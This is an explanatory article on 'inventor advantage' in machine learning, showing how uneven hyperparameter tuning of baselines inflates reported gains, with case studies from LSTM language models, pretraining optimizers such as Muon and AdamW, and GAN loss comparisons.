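# Inventor advantage in machine learning: why the reported gains of new methods shrink when others repeat the comparison

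## Background: how new methods are compared with old ones

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples, such as labelled photographs, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Much research in the field consists of proposing new methods, such as model designs, training procedures and ways of preparing data. The people who propose a method usually also run the test that shows it to be better than older ones. Inventor advantage is the part of their reported gain that disappears when others repeat the comparison.

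Researchers who introduce a new method usually test it on one or more benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with shared data that let different teams work on the same problem. They choose a metric, which is a measure of success such as the share of photographs a program labels correctly. They also choose baselines, the existing methods they will compare with the new one. They report the results in a table with a row for each method and a column for each benchmark, and the new method usually has the best figures.

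The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as an experimental control that shows how well one could do without the new idea. Researchers who propose a new method supply and monitor this control themselves, whereas in a drug trial other people often do so. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that these researchers typically choose which competing models to include, score those models again in the same session as their own, and decide which benchmarks to report.

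### A worked example

Suppose a team invents a method, New, for naming the bird in a photograph, and compares it with an established method, Old. All the figures that follow are made up. The benchmark has 10,000 photographs labelled with the correct names. The team uses 8,000 for training and keeps 1,000 as a validation set and 1,000 as a test set.

During training, the program adjusts its own internal numbers. The team must choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. One example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. A poor choice of hyperparameters can lower accuracy by several points, so the team tunes them, which means searching for the combination that gives the best score. The team trains New with 100 different combinations, scores each version on the validation set and keeps the best. The number of combinations tried, here 100,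 is the search budget. The team then scores the chosen version on the test set, which had no part in the choice, and gets 84.6%. This figure is fairer than the validation score because the best of 100 validation scores is partly luck.

The team downloads the published code for Old and runs it once with the default settings. Old scores 81.0% on the test set, and the team reports a gain of 3.6 points.

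A second team, which invented neither method, gives Old the same 100 trials and runs New once with the default settings in New's code.

| | Default settings, one run | Best of 100 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 81.0% | 84.9% |
| New | 80.7% | 84.6% |

New is 0.3 points behind Old in both columns. The published gain came from comparing tuned New (bottom right) with untuned Old (top left). Tuning improves either method by 3.9 points, and the first team credited nearly all of that improvement to its new method.

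The second team doesn't have good grounds for preferring Old either. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the program goes through the photographs. A number called the random seed fixes those choices, and changing it changes the score somewhat. If each method's score moves up and down by half a point across five seeds, a lead of 0.3 points (three photographs in a thousand) is very weak evidence that one method is better. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), a re-examination of methods that apply language models to networks of linked items, therefore asks researchers to report the mean, the spread and the number of runs. It adds that a difference too small to be statistically significant does not prove two methods equal. It also asks researchers to give baselines the same tuning budget as the new method and not to use test data in choosing settings, and both requirements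 apply to this example.

Real papers contain figures like Old's 81.0%. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the papers it analysed gave at least one method a significantly worse result than another paper had already published for that method.

### What inventor advantage is and what it is not

In the example, all 3.6 points are inventor advantage, yet nobody committed fraud. Both published figures are true, and the team may even have mentioned in the paper that it ran Old at its defaults. The team would have committed fraud if it had made up the 84.6%, or if it had tuned Old, seen it score 84.9% and hidden that result.

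In the example, the second team can run the first team's code and get 84.6% and 81.0% again, to the decimal if it uses the same seed. But New's advantage over Old does not hold up in a fair test. This problem differs from a result that nobody can repeat, where the second team would follow the instructions for New, get 79%, and be unable to reach the reported 84.6%. It also differs from code that fails to run, which leaves a claim unchecked, though the claim may still be right.

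*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) distinguishes work that others could repeat in principle, because the researchers shared enough material, from work whose results or conclusions hold up when someone repeats it. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) separates verifying a result, with methods as close as possible to the original, from verifying a conclusion, with independent methods. Machine learning is well suited to verifying results, because people can copy code, data and models. But *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers often revise their conclusions about which algorithm performs best when they change or widen the experiment. Inventor advantage is an error in the conclusion that favours whoever proposed the method.

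The obvious way to detect inventor advantage is an independent reproduction, in which people who did not propose the method repeat a published experiment. Such a repeat can itself go wrong. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) re-tested several methods for learning from databases under one standard tuning budget and compared their Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess, with those implied by the original papers. Methods with weak self-reported results, such as GraphSAGE, gained moderately, while RelGNN lost nearly 450 points. The re-testers may have caused part of that loss, because they had to rewrite RelGNN's code themselves and the standard budget may have been too small to explore its huge number of possible settings. They also included a method of their own, which scored slightly better than in an earlier report. A gain that shrinks in a reproduction is therefore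 evidence of inventor advantage only if the re-testers gave the new method a fair chance too.

### Early warnings

Statisticians were uneasy about such comparisons long before the present wave of AI. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand argued that simple methods for sorting cases into categories typically perform almost as well as sophisticated ones, and that the difference may be smaller than uncertainties the usual comparisons ignore. In a reply titled *Comment* (2006), Friedman agreed that developers often promote a new method as a "magic bullet", but added that an oversold method may still be an important advance.

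The phrase "self-assessment trap" comes from computational biology, where journals and referees required authors to compare their own algorithms with others. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) wrote in *The self‐assessment trap* that this made the authors "judge, jury and executioner". They surveyed 57 papers in which authors assessed their own methods and found none that presented its method as good but not the best. Most of the papers that claimed the best performance used only one or two metrics. Where authors used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them. Norel and colleagues thought much of the selective reporting could be inadvertent, though in some cases authors hid information or cut corners.

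*The self-assessment trap* (Simply Statistics, 2011), a blog post, describes a genomics meeting at which several speakers presented programs for matching short stretches of DNA. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and Bowtie, an older program, second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. The speakers had no stake in how their rivals ranked against each other, which supports this conclusion, but Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) point out in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* that authors busy with their own method may give none of the rivals enough attention to show what it can do.

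Their paper is the most detailed of the early warnings. They screened the titles of about 5,100 articles published in seven journals between 2010 and 2012, looking for work on supervised classification, or learning to sort cases into known categories. Of the 55 papers that compared methods on real data, 43 introduced a new method and only 12 were written purely to compare methods. None of the 43 concluded that the new method was worse than existing ones, while 5 of the 12 pure comparisons named no clear winner. The claims for new methods were often modest, however. Somewhat more than a third of the 43 papers claimed that the new method was better in general, and the others reported similar accuracy, in some cases with another benefit such as speed.

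The absence of failures has two possible explanations, which the survey could not separate. Authors may bias the comparison in favor of their own method, or they may publish only the methods that happened to do well. Boulesteix and colleagues imagined ten teams with the same useless idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets a good result by luck, and one adjusts the method until it fits the data, so journals publish two successes. Later, *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) tracked the same pairs of methods across papers. The newer method's win rate fell from 94.7% in the papers that introduced it to 64.3% in other people's papers.

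Boulesteix and colleagues proposed neutral comparisons as the remedy and set three conditions for them. The comparison must be the main purpose of the paper. The authors should be reasonably neutral, which rules out someone who published one of the competing methods six months earlier. They should also choose the methods, data sets and criteria rationally. On this view, the table in a paper that introduces a method illustrates that the method is promising, and other teams should carry out the real test.

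Researchers' habits have changed little in at least one area of machine learning. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) surveys methods based on SMOTE, a technique that adds artificial examples of a rare category to the training data. Of 69 studies that propose a method, 68 report that their own is the best overall. The exception is the only study with a plan registered in advance. Whenever a later study includes a method that an earlier study ranked best, it ranks that method below its own.

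### The allegiance effect in psychotherapy

Boulesteix and colleagues drew their parallels from clinical research, and the closest one is in psychotherapy, where treatments do better in trials run by their supporters. Researchers call this the allegiance effect. Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, reviewed 29 studies that compared treatments. They measured allegiance from the published papers, colleagues' ratings and the researchers' ratings of themselves, and the three measures together explained 69% of the variance in outcomes. Later estimates are much lower. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, pooled 30 meta-analyses, each of which combined the results of many trials, and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and outcome. This is a moderate association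 and explains about 7% of the variance. The size of the correlation depended partly on whether the reviewers themselves favoured the idea that allegiance causes bias.

The main objection to calling this bias is that researchers may support a treatment because it works better. The same objection applies to machine learning, where inventors may report a gain because there is one. *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, 2012) tested the objection on equally effective versions of trauma therapy, where allegiance should have predicted nothing. It still explained 12% of the variance. *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?* (Zimmerman and Marcus, 2024) found 19 pairs of studies in which researchers with opposite allegiances had compared the same two therapies for the same disorder,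 and the results of 10 pairs fitted the bias explanation. However, *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined trials of humanistic therapy and found that allegiance mattered for only two of five outcome comparisons.

The analogy with psychotherapy research is strongest where the researcher invented the therapy being tested. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) analysed 240 trials, most of which compared a therapy with a control condition such as a waiting list. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large when an author had an allegiance to it. When an author had developed the therapy and also supervised or trained the therapists, the factor was 2.39, although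 this estimate is based on six meta-analyses and has a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.99. The overall allegiance effect was significant only where nobody had checked that the therapists delivered the treatment as intended. The counterpart in machine learning would be a check that both the new method and the baseline ran properly.

The analogy with psychotherapy fails because the inventor of a machine learning method is nearly always the first to test it. Some psychotherapy trials come from researchers with no particular loyalty to the therapy, so a statistician can compare their results with those of loyal researchers. Machine learning seldom has a disinterested first test to compare with, so the psychotherapy percentages cannot serve as an estimate of inventor advantage.

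The other difference favours machine learning, because its comparisons are easier to repeat. A second trial of a therapy needs new patients and new therapists, but anyone who has the code and data, and can pay for the computing, can rerun a machine learning comparison, change only the tuning of the baseline, and see how much of the gain remains. Language models can now do part of this work with little human labour. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), they built simple baselines for 36 prediction tasks from studies in major scientific journals, and on 12 of them these baselines matched or beat the published deep learning method.

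## Language models: old designs tuned as hard as new ones

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. In the mid-2010s, researchers published a series of new designs that scored better and better on the same few benchmarks. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom compared two of the most successful new designs with a much older one. They had invented none of the three, and they tuned the hyperparameters of each with the same automatic search. The oldest design scored best on two of the three benchmarks.

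### Three designs with one tuner

The usual measure of a language model is perplexity. At each point in a test text, the model gives a probability p to the word that actually comes next. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/60 would have a perplexity of 60, as if it were guessing among 60 equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers call the quantity inside the outer brackets the loss, and later studies often report the loss instead of perplexity.

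The old design was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, published in 1997. It processes text one word at a time and uses adjustable gates to control what it keeps in memory, what it adds and what it passes on. The recurrent highway network (2016) extends the LSTM by updating the memory several times for each word. The NAS cell (2016) is a far more complex relative of the LSTM, chosen by an automated search from thousands of candidates.

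Melis and colleagues compared models of equal size, so that no design could win by being bigger. On the two benchmarks that test the prediction of whole words, every model had either 10 million or 24 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On the third, which tests the prediction of single characters, the sizes were 27 million and 46 million. They then tuned the hyperparameters with a "black-box" tuner, which chooses what to try next using only the settings it has already tried and their validation scores. It tuned six hyperparameters: the learning rate, the share of parameters spent on representing words, the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and three rates of dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). LSTMs with several layers had a seventh, another dropout rate. Weight decay and dropout are forms of regularisation, which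 keeps a model from memorising its training text.

The tuner ran about 1,500 trials for one four-layer LSTM. A grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters would need 5⁶, or 15,625, trials. The paper mistakenly gives 6⁵, or nearly 8,000. The authors expected even this grid to get only within 3 points of the tuner's best perplexity.

### The ranking turns over

The main benchmark was the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A large LSTM scored 78.4 on it in 2014, and by 2016 other researchers had reduced this to 69.0 with a better-regularised LSTM of 28 million parameters. The new designs had published scores in the mid-60s.

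| Design | Published perplexity | Retuned, 24 million parameters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

In the published results, the NAS cell is 5.0 points ahead of the LSTM and the highway network is 3.6 points ahead. After retuning, the LSTM leads the NAS cell by 1.4 points and the highway network by 3.9. Even an LSTM with 10 million parameters, at 59.6, beat the best published NAS cell, which had 54 million parameters and scored 62.4.

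All three designs improved, but the LSTM improved more than twice as much as either of the others. Melis and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more extensively, which they called "nearly unavoidable during model development". The NAS cell's inventors had likewise used a grid search and similar regularisation, which left less room for improvement. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their own set-up somehow favoured LSTMs.

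They also measured how much of a difference could be due to chance. Retraining the best models with new random seeds changed the perplexity by roughly 0.4 on the Penn Treebank. Repeating a run with the same seed changed it almost as much, because the hardware does not always add numbers in the same order. Taking all sources of noise together, they judged a perplexity gap of 1.0 to be robust.

The LSTM's lead over the highway network easily passes that test, but its lead over the NAS cell is more fragile. The LSTM was tuned with one, two and four layers, the NAS cell with only one. With one layer each, they scored 59.5 and 59.7, a tie. The LSTM also had slightly modified gates. With textbook gates, the four-layer version scored 61.3, behind the NAS cell, although a one-layer version with 10 million parameters scored 58.9. The NAS cell's published lead of 5 points clearly disappeared, but whether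 the LSTM is the better design is much less certain. The researchers themselves described the three designs as closely matched.

### The other two benchmarks

The LSTM won more clearly on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of the Penn Treebank. It scored 65.9, against 69.8 for the NAS cell and 75.6 for the highway network. Earlier researchers had usually reused settings tuned on the Penn Treebank for this benchmark. When Melis and colleagues did the same, their one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 instead of 65.9. That 10.4-point difference, due to tuning alone, is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three designs.

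On the third benchmark, Enwik8, where models predict single characters, the retuned models did not improve on published results. The LSTM and the highway network both scored 1.30 bits per character (lower is better) and the NAS cell scored 1.33, while the highway network's inventors had reached 1.27. Melis and colleagues trained for only 14 passes through the data, about a tenth as long as the inventors, so their Enwik8 results can't be used to judge whether the highway network's published lead was genuine.

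### A parallel result, and a new design that was better

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, independently got a similar result. Their three-layer LSTM, with standard gates and 24 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank. They chose their hyperparameters by trial and error and used a different optimizer, so the LSTM's good results did not depend on one team's tuning or code.

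Merity and colleagues had a stake in the result, because they were proposing their own regularisation technique, which randomly removes connections inside the LSTM's memory. Without it, the perplexity rose from 57.3 to 68.9, almost exactly the published LSTM figure of 69.0, so regularisation could account for the NAS cell's entire published lead. But they compared their carefully regularised LSTM with other people's published scores and did not retrain the NAS cell with the new technique. This favours the LSTM, so the comparison by Melis and colleagues is better evidence about the designs themselves.

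In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which processes the words of a passage together and learns which words are relevant to each other, instead of carrying a memory from word to word. Within a year or two it had beaten well-tuned LSTMs. It went on to displace them, and nearly all large language models now descend from it. The 2017 retests had shown that a particular set of claims rested on uneven tuning, but they were little evidence of how later designs would compare with the LSTM.

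Researchers then proposed many improvements to the Transformer. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested many of them in one shared codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did help were either minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. The latter group suggests that a modification's benefit can depend on details of the code its inventors used, which is a different problem from an undertuned baseline.

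### Optimizers said to be faster than AdamW

The most thorough recent retests concern optimizers. At each step of training, a program computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into changes to the parameters. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, divides each parameter's change by the typical size of its recent gradients. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat the parameters of a layer as a matrix, or grid of numbers, and adjust them jointly. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M, which can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of the change in each direction. It then applies approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength, so a few strong ones do not dominate.

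Researchers have often claimed that their new optimizers train a model twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten newer optimizers against AdamW in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pretraining accounted for over 95% of the cost of training the large Chinese model DeepSeek V3, so an optimizer that really was twice as fast would cut that cost by nearly half.

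They used models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of text ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For each optimizer they tuned one hyperparameter at a time, holding the others at their best values so far, and went round again until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. To measure speed they fitted a curve to AdamW's results,

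L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

where L is the loss and D the number of training tokens. The curve shows how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to match what Muon achieves with 10 billion, Muon's speed-up is 1.4×.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up over AdamW | After equal tuning, models up to 520 million parameters | At 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
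| Muon | 2× | about 1.3×, at most 1.4× | about 1.1× |
| SOAP | 1.4× | about 1.3×, at most 1.4× | about 1.1× |
| MARS | 2× | under 1.2× (average for its group) | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | under 1.2× (average for its group) | not tested |
| Sophia | 2× | no significant speed-up | not tested |

Much of the shortfall comes from one number. Several papers that proposed optimizers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. In a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast. An optimizer could therefore appear to double the speed of training without being any better than a tuned AdamW. (Weak baselines turn up in papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning too.)

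SOAP is an exception that supports this explanation, because its inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim of 1.4× was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. Giving both optimizers identical settings does not replace tuning each one separately. The Lion optimizer works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them.

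Sophia's inventors did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text. AdamW works best with a much lower learning rate on such text than on fully shuffled text, so the baseline was well tuned for a flawed set-up. Hall, Liang and Ma, three of the four people whose retest corrected this, had also helped to invent Sophia.

### Two retests that disagree

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar comparison in the same month but ranked the optimizers differently. They trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. AdEMAMix and MARS performed best in their largest runs, well ahead of the matrix-based optimizers that had led in the other study.

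They had a reason to favor one of the winners, AdEMAMix, because Pagliardini is one of its inventors. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so their study can't confirm or refute its first place. They did test MARS and found it slower than Muon.

Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of up to about 0.1 million tokens, where gradients are noisy and optimizers that smooth out noise have an advantage, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Semenov and colleagues' larger runs used batches of 1 million tokens, but with lower learning rates, some of them carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues are explaining a rival team's results here, though Semenov and colleagues also found that optimizer rankings change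 with batch size and length of training.

Small changes in settings can reverse a result, as Semenov and colleagues found when they retested SOAP. SOAP's inventors had used settings common in a popular codebase. Semenov's team let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak by the end of training instead of 10%, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and dropped an extra term from the loss. With those changes, AdamW overtook SOAP on a model with 583 million parameters. Wen and colleagues also tuned AdamW carefully but still found SOAP faster. Both teams made a serious attempt at equal tuning, yet they disagreed about which optimizer was better. Neither found the doubling of speed that proposers had claimed.

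### Whether the gain shrinks as models grow

The fall from 1.4× to 1.1× matters because commercial models are far larger than 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to their results and forecast that at 7 billion parameters the gain would be gone, and Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the shrinkage comes from poor tuning of the new optimizers at larger sizes. Running hundreds of trials on a big model takes too much compute, so researchers tune a small one and scale the settings up by some rule. As a model gets wider (more numbers in each layer), Qiu and colleagues adjust the learning rate by a formula specific to each optimizer and reduce the weight decay in proportion to the width. With these rules, Muon,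 SOAP and the older matrix-based optimizer Shampoo stayed about 1.4× faster than AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers kept the settings constant, the gain vanished as the models grew. When they gave Muon a scaling rule that suits AdamW, its speed-up fell below 1.1× at 1.4 billion parameters, much like the figure in the earlier study.

Small errors in tuning matter this much because loss falls very slowly as computing increases. If loss is proportional to C^(−a), where C is the amount of computing, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in C that is 1/a times as large. Estimates of a for language models go as low as 0.05, and at that value a method whose loss is 2% too high because of poor tuning appears to need about 40% more computing than it does. A slightly wrong weight decay can therefore hide a real speed-up.

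The methods section of the 2025 benchmark partly supports this criticism. As models grew, Wen and colleagues kept retuning four of AdamW's hyperparameters but only the learning rate for Muon, because small-scale tests suggested that Muon's other settings could stay fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, they checked their predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW. Both choices reduced the computing needed but could have favoured the baseline. However, Qiu and colleagues searched extensively only at their smallest model size, and their main comparison used about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the fall to 1.1× was clearest at eight times that amount. Their work makes it likely that tuning caused part of the shrinkage, but doesn't show how much.

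The forecast for 7 billion parameters was weak. For a model of that size trained on 140 billion tokens, the published formulas give losses about 0.002 apart, less than the typical error of either formula (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon). Tests on larger models have since had the opposite result. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters on trillions of tokens for *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a report from the chip maker NVIDIA. Muon and SOAP consistently did better than AdamW, and the advantage was clearest with very large batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results got worse.

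These runs are the best evidence that some of the gain remains at a realistic size, but they are not a clean test of the forecast. They used far more text per parameter, and the team used a matching rule to carry learning rates from one optimizer to another, while the earlier benchmark tuned each optimizer separately. The NVIDIA team also included its own improved version of SOAP, which did slightly better than Muon. But the team did not invent Muon, and other companies have also adopted it. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon.

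### Faster by which measure

Wen and colleagues measured training by the amount of text used, assuming that good software keeps the extra computing for matrix-based optimizers below 10%. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, also measured time. They tried 23 settings for each optimizer and then ran the best ones with five random seeds. With equal amounts of training text, Muon had the lower test loss in every pair of runs on two tiny language models (17.7 million and 33.6 million parameters). With equal training time, AdamW was ahead by 3% to 7% on a measure of average loss over the run, because Muon's calculations took up more than half the training time. The programs were unoptimised and ran on a single chip, so the result about time may not apply to large models.

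In the same experiment, Akhtar and colleagues calculated how much worse than its best each optimizer would do on average, across their language and image models, if a researcher tried only some of the 23 settings. With one randomly chosen setting, the loss measure was 7.5% worse for AdamW and 13.7% worse for Muon. With ten settings, both shortfalls were below 1%. A small search budget therefore favours AdamW even when both optimizers get the same number of trials, because a poorly chosen setting worsens AdamW's results less. Whether that counts as bias or as a real advantage of AdamW depends on how much tuning its users will be able to do.

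Pretraining loss may also be the wrong thing to measure for a developer who intends to fine-tune a larger model. Developers usually fine-tune a model after pretraining by training it further on a narrower task, which can make it forget some of what it knew. For *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained nearly 600 models with 30 million to 600 million parameters and fine-tuned them about 29,000 times in all. Muon consistently gave the lower pretraining loss, but once the models had seen enough text, those pretrained with AdamW learned the new task better and forgot less. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest models and at only 10 in the largest.

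### Muon as the new baseline

Researchers now promote new optimizers by comparing them with Muon. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports reaching a well-tuned Muon's final loss up to 1.33 times as fast on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Three of the researchers behind the 2025 benchmark also helped invent a new method, Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix fixed during training so that only its direction changes. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes the method, reports that at 1.2 billion parameters Muon with Hyperball is 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon is about 10% faster.

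Both sets of figures come from the proposers' own experiments. The Hyperball paper also gives results from a public contest in which entrants try to bring a fixed model to a target loss in as few steps as possible. Hyperball cut AdamW's step count from 5,625 to 4,875, though the AdamW figure comes from a single run. Muon needed 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, which lowered its final loss by only 0.0008.

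## Image generators and metric learning: every method given the same search

The language model studies compared network designs and optimizers. Image researchers often compare loss functions, the formulas that measure during training how badly a network is doing. They can swap one loss for another without changing the rest of the program, which makes a fair test easier. They hold the network fixed, give every loss the same hyperparameter search and see which gains remain. One team did this for programs that generate images, and another for programs that measure how similar two images are. Neither team had proposed any of the methods it compared. Both concluded that the methods performed similarly, but stated this more strongly than the results in their tables justify.

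### Seven image generators on one network

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes both real and generated images and estimates the probability D that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the generator to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. GANs were the leading image generators until diffusion models overtook them.

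The 2014 paper that introduced GANs gave two versions of the generator's loss. Training lowers the average of log(1 − D) over the generated images in the minimax version, and raises the average of log D in the non-saturating version. Both push D upwards, but the non-saturating loss pushes much harder when the generator is still bad. If D is 0.01, for example, a small rise in D changes log D about 100 times as much as it changes log(1 − D).

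Later variants changed the loss further. In WGAN, the discriminator's output can be any number instead of a probability, and training clips the discriminator's parameters to a small range so that the output cannot change abruptly between similar images. WGAN-GP replaces the clipping with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the loss that controls how fast the output changes. DRAGAN applies a similar penalty close to the real images. LSGAN uses squared errors. BEGAN's discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it.

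Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared all seven in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, at a time when nobody had established which worked best. None of the seven had been designed for the network they used, which came from another GAN. BEGAN needed a different discriminator, which they kept to about the same size. They trained on four collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA).

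For each variant on each data set, they drew 100 random combinations of hyperparameters from wide ranges. The learning rate, for example, could range from 0.00001 to 0.01. That made 2,800 training runs for the GANs alone. They then trained each variant another 50 times with its best combination and new random seeds. Repeating the experiments would take about 6.85 years on one graphics processor of the time.

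The score was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An existing image classifier, Inception, converts every real and every generated image into a list of numbers that describe its content. The FID compares the two collections of lists:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here μ is the average list, Σ is a matrix that records how the numbers vary together, r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The first term grows when the generated images differ from real ones on average, and the second grows when their variety differs, as when a generator produces only some of the ten digits. A lower FID is better, but zero is unattainable in practice, because even two sets of real CIFAR-10 photographs had an FID of 5.19.

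WGAN's results show why a search was necessary. With the recommended settings on this network, it scored 154.5 on CIFAR-10 and 97.9 on CelebA. After the search, it scored 55.2 and 41.3.

| GAN variant | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax (original) | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating (original) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
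| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

### The best score depends on the number of tries

These figures describe what each variant can do after 100 tries. To see what a smaller search would have found, Lucic and colleagues drew k of the 100 results at random, noted the lowest FID among them, and repeated this 5,000 times. For each variant, they plotted the average of these lowest scores against k, which gives a curve that falls as the search budget grows.

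Two researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same two methods, without either making a mistake, because they tried different numbers of settings. Suppose, with made-up figures, that half of all settings for method A give an FID of 60 (lower is better), that one setting in 20 for method B gives 50, and that all other settings are useless. A researcher who tries three settings of each has an 88% chance of getting 60 from A and only a 14% chance of getting 50 from B, so A will usually look better. A researcher who tries 50 settings of each has a 92% chance of finding a good setting for B, so B will usually look better.

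In the real curves, a weaker variant with a large budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget. With few tries, the results varied so much that no comparison was statistically meaningful. A table that gives only each method's best score, without the number of tries, therefore can't show which method is better. Lucic and colleagues asked researchers to report the distribution of scores at a stated budget instead.

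### The conclusion against the table

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the variants reach similar scores after enough tuning, and found no evidence that any variant consistently beats the original non-saturating GAN. Their table only partly supports the first conclusion. On CIFAR-10, WGAN, WGAN-GP and the non-saturating GAN score similarly, at 55.2, 55.8 and 58.5. But on CelebA, WGAN-GP scores 30.0 and the non-saturating GAN 55.0. Across the 50 reruns, scores typically varied by 1.0 for WGAN-GP and 3.3 for the non-saturating GAN, so chance in training cannot explain the 25-point gap.

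The second statement is harder to defend, because WGAN has a lower average FID than the non-saturating GAN on all four data sets. The difference on MNIST is 0.1, which is noise, but on the other three it is 5.0, 3.3 and 13.7. With 50 reruns, the uncertainty in each average is about a seventh of the variation between single runs, so these three differences are well beyond what chance would produce.

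Two points still partly support the conclusion. First, the 50 reruns all used the one combination of settings that had done best, so they don't measure the luck involved in finding it. A second random draw of 100 combinations might have included a better one for the non-saturating GAN. Second, the non-saturating GAN was easier to use. In another experiment, the researchers tried 50 settings per variant from narrower ranges that had worked on Fashion-MNIST. Those ranges worked well on the other data sets for the non-saturating GAN and less well for WGAN.

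The table does show that no variant is best on every dataset. WGAN-GP has the best score on CelebA and the worst on MNIST. An inventor who tested only on CelebA's faces could have reported a large and genuine gain for WGAN-GP over every other variant, but one who tested only on MNIST's digits would probably have dropped the idea.

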